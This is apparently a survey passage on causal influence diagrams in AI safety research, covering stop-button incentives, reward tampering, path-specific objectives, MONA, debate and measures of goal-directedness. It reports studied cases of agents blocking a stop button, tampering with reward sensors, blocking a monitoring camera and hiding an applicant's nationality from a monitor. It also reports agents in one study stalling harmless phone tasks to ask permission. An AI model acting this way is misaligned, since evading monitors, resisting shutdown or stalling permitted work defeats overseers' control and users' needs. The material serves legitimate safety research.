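
An edited model removes only the paths that its designers cut. In Holtman's example of an indirect incentive, an agent with a stop button considers threatening people to make them produce paperclips. In the agent's planning world, the button has no effect on the agent, but people may still believe that it works. The model may therefore predict that threats will work better if the agent first blocks access to the button. This leaves a path from the agent's action, through people's access to the button and their response to the threat, to the number of paperclips.

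If overseers could always reach the button first, the plan would fail in the model and the incentive would disappear. Holtman also proposes a device that stops the agent when its expected utility in the planning world exceeds a limit, since a very high value may mean the agent has found a way to gain too much power. But this works only if the limit is low enough for the device to stop the agent before it starts on the plan.

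Learning can also remove arrows that the designers wanted to keep. A lookup table of what followed each past state could fit the agent's whole record without using the agent's actions. In that model, no action makes a difference, so the planner has no basis for choosing one. Holtman expects a large record, random exploration and a preference for simple models to prevent this in most cases.

A more accurate model can create other problems. Suppose the reward function uses a paperclip count that a sensor sends to the agent's computer. If the model includes the sensor and the computer in enough detail, the planner can find ways to raise the count by tampering with either.

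Holtman suggests capping the reward at each step and adding alarms around the equipment. With a cap of 5,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, no plan can earn more than $5{,}000 / (1 - 0.99) = 500{,}000$ in total. If the penalty for setting off an alarm is 200 times that total, even a tampering plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms has an expected penalty of 1,000,000, twice the maximum reward, so tampering isn't worthwhile. The path from action to sensor to reward remains, and the protection depends on the model correctly estimating the 1% risk.

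These designs suit systems that plan with an explicit model. In theory, designers could train any reinforcement learner to copy a counterfactual planner by rewarding it for choosing the planner's action, but Holtman warns that training might take impractically long. He considers the stop-button design much easier to adapt to learners without a model.

### Ignoring effects that pass through one variable

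In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt apply path cutting to any variable that designers want to protect from manipulation. They call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's political beliefs are an example. Designers can give a recommender an objective that ignores whatever it would gain by changing those beliefs, so they don't have to decide which beliefs it should encourage.

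Let $\mathbf{Z}$ be the protected variables, and choose a default action $\bar{a}$. Up to a constant, the path-specific objective scores an action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\,a}.$$

This is the utility if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$, while the protected variables develop as they would have after $\bar{a}$. The corresponding diagram omits the arrows into future values of $\mathbf{Z}$ from the agent's actions and from the unprotected part of the state. This leaves no path from the decision to $\mathbf{Z}$, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on $\mathbf{Z}$.

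The real environment still has those arrows, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that the agent's incentives come from the edited graph because its policy is optimal for that graph. The same reasoning applied to Q-learning and the off switch.

The paper illustrates the path-specific objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it expects no benefit from the short path and takes the long one.

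If the person falls into the river by accident, the second agent takes the short path, because the person's current position no longer blocks it. The objective therefore lets an agent respond to a protected variable without giving it a reason to change that variable. In a test where the second agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident but still averaged 0.9 on a measure that subtracted 11 for each push. The ordinary agent scored −1 without any random actions.

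The designers also have to estimate how $\mathbf{Z}$ would have developed. They can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its current value. For effects that extend beyond a single step, they can't determine the correct answer from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. Several earlier remedies, including current-reward-function optimisation and scoring a recommender by users' original opinions, amount to different ways of making this estimate.

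### When the protected variable drifts anyway

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the objective on 20 recommenders in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, since they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service. They did not change the gradient updates. They changed the score that the outer loop used to choose which recommenders to copy, calculating it as if preferences had followed one of the three estimates.

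Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed preference drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing how loyalty developed. They increased training time by less than 15%. Context swapping reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

Preferences still drifted under every version. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changed preferences faster by showing each user the same topics more often.

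The method is therefore safe only if the protected variable is stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. For example, a recommender could seriously harm a user if the articles that interest them most also radicalise them, even if it gains nothing from their new beliefs. A single bad example can show that a variable is unstable, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt know of no general way to prove that one is stable.

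### A language model at four stages

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, Everitt and colleagues draw separate diagrams for supervised learning, reward modelling and partly observed environments. Together these diagrams cover most of the stages that a tool-using language model goes through, and the nodes differ from stage to stage.

| Stage | What the model observes | Decision | Utility | What the decision can affect on the way to the utility |
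|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Earlier text from a fixed corpus | Probabilities for the next token | Log of the probability given to the actual token | Nothing in the corpus |
| Tuning on human ratings | A prompt | A response | Score from a reward model | Possibly the ratings that train the reward model |
| Tuning with tools | A prompt, past actions and tool results | A message or tool call at each step | Score from a grader | Files, websites and possibly the grader |
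| Use after training | The same, plus any stored notes | A message or tool call at each step | None that the model receives | Depends on the utility that the analyst assumes |

In the second stage, the path to the ratings depends on the training schedule. A reward model learns from people's feedback and then scores the system's outputs. In the diagram by Everitt and colleagues, the reward at step $i$ is

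$$R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \ldots, D_{i-1}),$$

where $M$ is the reward model and $D_1, \ldots, D_{i-1}$ are the earlier pieces of feedback. Since people give feedback on what the system has already done, its first action can affect $D_1$, which affects later rewards. The diagram therefore admits an ICI on the feedback. If developers collect all the feedback beforehand and then freeze the reward model, this path disappears even though the network and the tuning algorithm are the same.

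Freezing the reward model doesn't make its scores correct. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues give the evaluator its own node, with arrows only from the facts it can observe. Suppose a model labels programs as correct or incorrect, and an engineer checks its answers. If 5% of the programs contain a bug that the engineer always misses, a model that reports every bug scores 0.95, and one that predicts the engineer's verdict scores 1. They prove that if a system can learn to predict an evaluator's mistakes, every system that is optimal under this feedback will imitate the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs.

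They also draw separate diagrams for the true environment and for a system's beliefs about it. This resembles Holtman's division, but the system doesn't have to be a planner. They say their results apply equally to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

### Choosing a utility after training

A deployed language model with frozen weights receives no reward, so the analyst has to decide what its utility node represents. It could represent the reward from training, for example, or the goal in the current prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives a reason to consider the goal in the prompt. It argues that when a prompt gives a model a deceptive goal, that goal can explain the resulting deception even if the model has no goal of its own. None of the paper's experiments could show that a deceptive objective had originated in the model.

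If the prompt supplies the goal, it plays much the same role as Holtman's input terminal. Suppose a coding agent reads its instructions from a file that it can edit. If its utility at each step depends on the file's contents at that time, it could gain by replacing a hard task with an easy one, and the diagram admits an ICI on the file. If the agent instead judges the future by the instructions it has already read, the path that created this incentive disappears. The model, tools and file are the same in both cases, so an engineer would need evidence about how the agent treats its instructions before choosing a diagram.

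### Training without credit for later steps

*MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, tests whether changing the reinforcement learning stage can remove incentives in a language model. At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{j-i}r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

while their method maximises only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

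Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. In the diagram, an approval node replaces all later rewards. For the reason given in the section on tampering, the agent can then have an ICI only on what immediately follows its action. This still includes the approval, so the agent could gain by misleading the overseer.

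They compared the methods in three environments. The first two use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the third is a small gridworld without a language model.

| Task | Multi-step reward hack | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then write code that passes them | Write correct but trivial tests | High reward, poor results on held-out tests | Lower reward, better results on held-out tests |
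| Summarise a loan application, then decide using only the summary | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Uses nationality to score higher | Roughly the best score possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |

In the loan data, the correct decision always matched a rule based on nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. With both methods, the model learned to avoid the penalty almost completely, but with ordinary training it also learned to hide the information in its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English teacher than for a Welsh one.

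To check that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. This intervention is better evidence than the scores because it directly tests for a path from nationality to the decision.

The camera task shows why the length of the planning horizon matters. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so a second box is worth up to 100 extra steps. A planner that looks only one step ahead gets no credit for a box it will push in later, so it has no reason to block the camera first. Planners with longer horizons found the hack. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the planner needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons were still long enough for the task and too short for the hack.

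A mistake in the loan experiment suggests that earlier training can also affect the outcome. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. The model still avoided mentioning nationality and encoded it indirectly. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before the reinforcement learning stage, and so rarely tried the behaviour that would have been rewarded more. The diagram of that stage includes the reward but not this tendency, so even a correct diagram with the correct numbers would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

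*MONA* still allows single-step hacks, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. It may also prevent useful strategies that an overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that experts at first took for a blunder. They therefore didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

### Systems with several parts

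The protection can also fail if the approval comes from another part of the system. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the result of its decision as the approval. The model again learned to encode nationality in its summaries, because this helped the frozen copy make profitable decisions. The new diagram has a path from the summary, through the frozen copy's decision, to the approval.

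An engineer can draw the frozen copy as a chance node because its policy doesn't change. If both parts are learning, each may adapt to the other, so both need decision nodes. In a multi-agent influence diagram, every decision and utility node belongs to a particular agent. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes how this lets an analyst treat an adversary's choice as a strategic decision instead of a random event.

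Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram for debate, a proposal in which two systems argue for different answers and a person chooses the winner. Each system's statements affect the person's judgement, and the judgement determines both rewards. Each system can therefore gain reward by influencing the judgement, whether or not its answer is true.

Debate is meant to let one system gain by exposing the other's mistakes, but the graph alone doesn't show whether their interests conflict. If both systems earned a reward whenever the person accepted the first system's answer, the arrows would be the same, but neither system would gain by criticising that answer. An analyst therefore also needs the reward functions to tell whether the systems are competing or colluding.

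Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services are a larger case, in which many specialised systems with narrow, short-term goals pass outputs to one another. One service might forecast sales, a second plan prices and a third write advertisements. Everitt and colleagues give each service its own decision and utility nodes, but acknowledge that the collection as a whole isn't naturally viewed as an agent.

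An analyst could test every service and find that none has an ICI on, say, customers' spending habits, but the services together might still change those habits as a side effect. If the company kept or replaced services according to total sales, this would add an outer selection loop that none of the separate diagrams would show.

The diagram also depends on which parts the analyst treats as agents. Some training proposals use earlier models to help evaluate later ones. Everitt and colleagues treat the earlier models as part of the process that generates feedback, because drawing them as agents made the diagram complicated without adding much insight. This simplification is reasonable if the earlier models are frozen, but it would be misleading if they were still learning from rewards that the new model could influence.

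### Agents that draw their own diagrams

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues had a language-model agent draw a diagram of its task and consult it. They tested this method on 4,050 cases involving harmful code. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

| Prompt | Refused | Harmful code achieved its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17.8% | 69.9% |
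| With safety instructions | 30.8% | 54.2% |
| With a causal influence diagram | 46.9% | 41.8% |

Three other models also refused more often and caused less harm with the diagram. On a separate set of phone tasks, some agents completed fewer harmless requests, mostly because they stopped to ask permission before reading text messages.

These figures alone don't show that the causal arrows caused the difference, since the prompt also told the models to think about how to act more safely. The software checked the diagrams for structural errors such as loops and disconnected nodes, but not for false claims about cause and effect. A diagram could therefore omit the arrow from running a program to leaking a user's data and still pass the check.

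The diagram also constrains the agent less than a planning world does. A language model can ignore its diagram, whereas Holtman's planner has to choose the action that is best according to the diagram its designers give it.

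## How can one test whether a system is the agent that a diagram describes?

The results so far are about decision and utility nodes, so they help only if the right variables have those labels. Suppose a rock is the perfect size to block a pipe. Someone could draw its size as a decision and the lack of water flow as a utility. The arrow from size to flow would be correct, and the size would be optimal, but the rock isn't trying to do anything. An engineer therefore needs a way to check whether a system is the agent in the diagram.

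### Justifying the labels by prediction

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, Everitt and colleagues adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. On this view, a diagram's labels are justified if treating the system as an agent with the utility shown predicts its behaviour well. The utility need not correspond to anything physical, such as a number in a computer's memory. The diagram of a deployed system that no longer receives rewards can therefore still include a utility node, if the system acts as if it were optimising its training reward.

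The stance applies to any architecture because it depends only on behaviour. But Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent "knows" the kind of problem it faces, either because its designers built it for that problem or because it has trained on similar ones. They also acknowledge that treating a system as rational draws attention away from mistakes caused by limited computing power or by inputs designed to fool it. They add that a system is hard to model this way if it starts out as an agent but becomes less goal-directed when it modifies itself or breaks.

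A wrong label can also predict well by accident. For example, the theory that a rock wants to block a pipe correctly predicts that the rock will keep blocking it.

### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* rules out the rock by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

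*Discovering Agents* illustrates the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse makes a choice, $D$, to go left or right. It may slip on ice, so its final position, $X$, matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$ and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility, $U$, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

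A mechanised causal graph adds a node for the mechanism behind each variable. Here $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde{X}$ is the slipperiness of the ice ($p$), and $\tilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be ($q$). An arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ means that the mouse would change its rule if the slipperiness changed.

To find these arrows, an experimenter changes one mechanism, lets the mouse learn about the change, and checks whether its rule is different. The table shows the results for a mouse that maximises its chance of getting the cheese.

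| Conditions | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Does the rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 | It goes right |
| Cheese usually on the left ($q = 0.1$) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes, it goes left |
| Ice usually reverses its choice ($p = 0.25$) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes, it goes left |
| Mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up, and $p$ changes | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
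| Ice sends it left or right at random, and $q$ changes | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

The second and third rows give arrows to $\tilde{D}$ from $\tilde{U}$ and $\tilde{X}$. The last two rows show what the mouse wants for its own sake. In the fourth row, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse stops caring about the ice, so its position was only a means to getting the cheese. The mouse's interest in the cheese doesn't depend on any further variable, but in the last row the mouse stops adapting because its choice has no effect. *Discovering Agents* calls an arrow terminal if it has both of these properties. The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ is terminal, so $D$ is a decision and $U$ is a utility. $X$ is a chance node.

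A wind-up toy that always goes right would behave exactly like the mouse under the original conditions and get the cheese 70% of the time. But it would go right in every row, so its direction is a chance node and the diagram contains no agent.

### Three algorithms and their assumptions

The paper turns this procedure into three algorithms:

- **Finding the mechanised graph.** The first algorithm holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other responds. It repeats this for every pair, then works out which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.
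- **Labelling the nodes.** The second labels a variable a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.
- **Going back.** The third starts from a diagram with labels and works out which mechanisms should affect each decision rule. An engineer can use it to derive predictions from a proposed diagram and then test them.

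The first two algorithms provably recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms. Every agent must also break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way. Only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. Each connected group of decisions and utilities must belong to a single agent.

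The proof assumes optimal responses, so it is less general than the definition. A learner that adapts badly, or gets stuck before finding the better policy, might look like the wind-up toy. Trained networks can also break the assumption about ties, because two training runs with different starting weights may settle on different but equally good policies. An experimenter could mistake that difference for a response to the change.

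### Plausible diagrams that were wrong

One of the paper's examples is the recommender scored by users' original opinions. Its diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on users' influenced opinions. But suppose the model that predicts users' clicks learns from past user data. If users reacted differently to posts, the data would change, which would change the click model and, in turn, the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph therefore has a path from the mechanism behind influenced opinions, through the mechanism behind utility, to the decision rule. By the paper's definition, the recommender is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

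The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not the click model depends on users' reactions in this way. *Discovering Agents* concludes that one can trust an incentive analysis based on such a diagram only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows. A reward model trained on people's ratings seems to violate this demanding condition, because the way people rate outputs affects how the model computes rewards.

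The other example is actor-critic learning, in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor chooses actions based on those estimates. A plausible diagram shows only the critic as an agent, with the accuracy of its estimates as its utility. No path runs from the estimates through the state of the world or the reward to that utility, so the diagram rules out an ICI on either. Yet the actor and critic together steer the world towards high reward. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

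The algorithms instead find two agents, because the actor also adapts. Its utility is the critic's rating of the action it chooses. The single-agent test for ICIs doesn't apply to a diagram with two agents, but an analyst can also draw the actor and critic as one agent that maximises reward. This simpler diagram correctly shows an ICI on both the state and the reward.

The labelling algorithm makes mistakes when a connected group doesn't correspond to one agent. If a person and a robot share the same utility, it treats them as a single agent. If an agent's decision has no path to that agent's utility, and can affect it only because another agent adapts to the first agent's policy, the algorithm labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance nodes.

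### What counts as the system, and which variables count

An experimenter changes the consequences of a system's outputs and checks whether the outputs change. This requires no knowledge of the system's weights or code, so the same test works for a planner, a neural network or a company. But the result depends on what the experimenter counts as part of the system.

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat won't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, *Discovering Agents* counts a reinforcement learning system as an agent when the experimenter treats training as part of the system, but generally not the frozen policy that training produces.

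Whether a system adapts to such a change can depend on its architecture. A planner that keeps updating its model of the world could learn that the ice now reverses its choices and change direction without retraining. A network with fixed weights might behave identically until the ice changed, then keep going the wrong way. A language model with fixed weights might still adapt if its prompt described the change.

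Including training also makes it fairly easy for a system to count as an agent. If developers rewarded an image classifier for wrong answers instead of right ones, retraining would change its answers. The classifier together with its training therefore counts as an agent whose utility is its score, although it cannot influence what is in the photographs.

The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and whether its readings are correct. If the analyst includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the analyst leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the analyst leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer chooses a blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer. All three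 diagrams are reasonable, even though they label the thermometer differently.

Analysts can also merge variables. Everitt and colleagues point out that the reward function in their tampering diagram could be part of the state. The merged diagram would still be accurate, but it would no longer show separate paths for changing the world and changing how the world is scored.

*Discovering Agents* recommends choosing variables that matter to the agent or to the people analysing it, and that an experimenter can measure and change. The possible values of each variable should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another.

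### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise this approach because it gives only a yes-or-no answer and never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. They note that one can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism nodes, and that the algorithms find an agent only when the drawing includes them. Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on Dennett's idea and calculates how well a utility function predicts behaviour.

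For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. These policies, written $\Pi_{\mathcal{U}}^{\text{maxent}}$, represent agents with the same goal but different levels of competence. The MEG of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\mathcal{U}}^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}^D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

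In words, it is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's decisions than a uniformly random guess would.

Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its behaviour has an average log probability of $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ for a random guess. Its MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

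MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change MEG, and that MEG is zero if the system's decisions can't affect its utility. They also prove that if a system influences a target only through other variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. In the icy grid, the mouse therefore appears at least as goal-directed towards its position as towards the cheese. Distinguishing these two goals requires an experiment like the one in the fourth row of the table.

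MEG also can't distinguish the mouse from the wind-up toy under the original conditions. Going right is the only optimal choice there, so both get the maximum score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that scores may not carry over to new conditions and suggest measuring MEG under interventions as a possible remedy.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The first experiment used an optimal policy with some of its actions replaced by random ones. As the share of random actions rose from 10% to 50%, MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2. When the algorithm could search for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, MEG fell from 26.1 to 2.9 over the same range.

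They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal. An optimal policy's MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The best-fitting utility function still gave a MEG of about 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares.

MEG depends heavily on the choice of target variables. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the utility functions are flexible enough, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. A low score may just mean that nobody measured the variable the system was pursuing.

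### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities should allow:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

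Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average return on the task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average return from random actions, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the highest average return that any policy with the model's level of ability could achieve. For example, if random actions produce a 14 cm tower, the model is able to build a 17 cm tower, and it actually builds a 16 cm tower, its score is $2/3$.

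The tasks involve stacking three to five blocks. In one, the model must build the tallest two-block tower it can, and it can measure each block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a single block's height, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it worked just as carefully on the full task. Other tasks require the model to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes despite random disruptions.

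They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before moving on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

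The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Long prompts didn't fully explain the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same subtasks in a single conversation.

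These results make it risky to draw the goal in a prompt as a model's only utility. In a diagram with tower height as the only utility, extra measurements have value and carry no penalty, so an optimal agent would keep measuring until it was confident. Most of the models stopped earlier. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught them to keep answers short or finish quickly, and in that case the diagram would need another utility node. The study excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's responses.

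### Changing the task and looking inside

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also argues that behavioural measures fail when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that a system with the wrong goals might behave well because doing so serves those goals. They therefore combined behavioural tests with an analysis of a model's internal activations.

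In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigated grids to reach a goal. It chose optimal actions less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the appearance of particular grids.

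Another of their tests resembles the mouse experiment. In one grid, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it collected the key every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. A model that collected the key only to reach the goal would no longer detour to get it. GPT-OSS-20B still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

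The model therefore adapted a lot, but not completely. A diagram with the goal as the only utility predicts most of its behaviour. The key still influenced the model, which could mean that the model placed some value on it or was just distracted by it.

The researchers could decode a rough map of the agent's and goal's positions from the model's activations, as well as plans for several moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. This kind of evidence can help show whether a bad move came from a mistaken belief about the grid or from a different goal, which the move alone can't reveal.

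### Is retraining practical for large models?

If an experimenter includes training in the system, finding an arrow into the decision rule requires at least two training runs under different conditions. Even the mouse's six-node graph has 30 ordered pairs to check, each under many settings of the other four nodes. Only arrows into the decision rule require retraining, but pretraining a large language model again for each of them would be unrealistic. MacDermott and colleagues describe the algorithms as theoretical rather than practical. The paper that introduced them suggests running the experiments in software simulations, where they require few resources, or as thought experiments.

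However, researchers may not need a full graph. If two sets of training runs differ only in one mechanism and reliably produce different policies, then the policy responds to that mechanism. Showing that it never responds is much harder, because the experimenter would have to try every relevant change.

Researchers can also repeat only the last stage of training. *MONA* reports an accidental test of this kind, in which the reward for mentioning an applicant's nationality was reversed and the model still avoided mentioning it. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the model didn't adapt to that change, although an optimal agent would have. The result applies to reinforcement learning from that particular pretrained model, and a different starting point might have produced a different result.

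Changing the prompt or the environment, as Arghal and colleagues did, is easier still, but it tests whether a finished model adapts to what it reads. A model could respond sensibly to a description of a new reward and still behave differently after being trained on that reward. An engineer who wants to predict the effects of further training needs at least some retraining experiments, perhaps on smaller models, and evidence that the results carry over to the large one.

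## Does a capable system have to know the causal structure of its environment?

A causal influence diagram shows the routes by which a system could gain reward, whether or not the system knows about them. A system exploits a route deliberately if it represents the route in some way and chooses actions because of it, and blindly if it happened to try those actions during training and they were reinforced. Africa and Ting's language models may have learned to inflate their own grades blindly.

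The difference affects when an engineer should expect tampering. A system with no model of how its actions lead to tampering has to discover it by chance during training, so the training records may show it. A system with such a model could tamper for the first time after training, as soon as an opportunity appears.

A change to the environment can distinguish the two cases, as with the mouse in the previous section. If engineers move the tile that resets a robot's reward and tell the robot where the tile is now, only a robot that was using the tile deliberately can go straight to it.

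### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can cope with a wide enough range of changes. These changes, called shifts, alter a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. A shift might fix the variable at one value, add a constant to it, or flip it from true to false. Shifts can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability $q$ and another otherwise. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain.

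Regret is the expected utility that the agent loses by not acting optimally. After a shift $\sigma$, it is

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U],$$

where $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best one. If an agent has zero regret under every mixture of shifts, then for almost all diagrams its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility. This includes variables that the agent never observes. If regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any of these shifts.

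The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor prescribes a painkiller without knowing which patients have disease X or disease Y. Suppose the painkiller is worth 4 to a patient with Y and −1 to a patient without it. If a share $p$ of patients have Y, prescribing is worth $4p - (1-p) = 5p - 1$ on average, and not prescribing is worth 0.

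Suppose someone cures Y in a random share $1-q$ of the patients and tells the doctor what the share is. Prescribing is then worth $5pq - 1$, so an optimal doctor prescribes only if $q$ is above $1/(5p)$. An observer who finds this switching point can calculate $p$, and can do the same in wards where X is different.

| Ward | Doctor prescribes if $q$ is above | Share of patients with Y before the cure |
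|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Nobody has X | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Everybody has X | 0.25 | 0.8 |

Changing X changes how many patients have Y, so X must cause Y. The ordinary ward's 0.5 is a mixture of 0.4 and 0.8, so a quarter of its patients have X. The observer has now worked out the full causal model from the prescriptions alone.

Another doctor might know that the diseases occur together but believe that Y causes X. This doctor would expect half the patients in every ward to have Y and would always switch at 0.4. In the ward where everybody has X, the doctor would withhold painkillers worth up to 0.6 per patient. A guarantee that regret stays below 0.6 therefore rules out this mistaken model, but a looser guarantee doesn't.

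Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two possible decisions and two hidden variables. When they allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in utility between the decisions, the method still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculated the optimal decision rather than training an agent to find it, and had the agent choose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret limit.

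### An assumption that excludes tampering

The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could ignore that state. It also excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that makes another more erratic without ever changing the average utility. An agent needs a causal model to cope with the shifts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. If the training data fits both X causing Y and Y causing X, no learning algorithm can guarantee good decisions after all these shifts without further assumptions.

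The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any environment variable upstream of its utility. Image classification satisfies this, but most reinforcement learning doesn't. The assumption rules out every path that could create an instrumental control incentive (ICI), so the theorem as proved doesn't apply to an agent that can influence its reward function, its sensors or its shutdown button.

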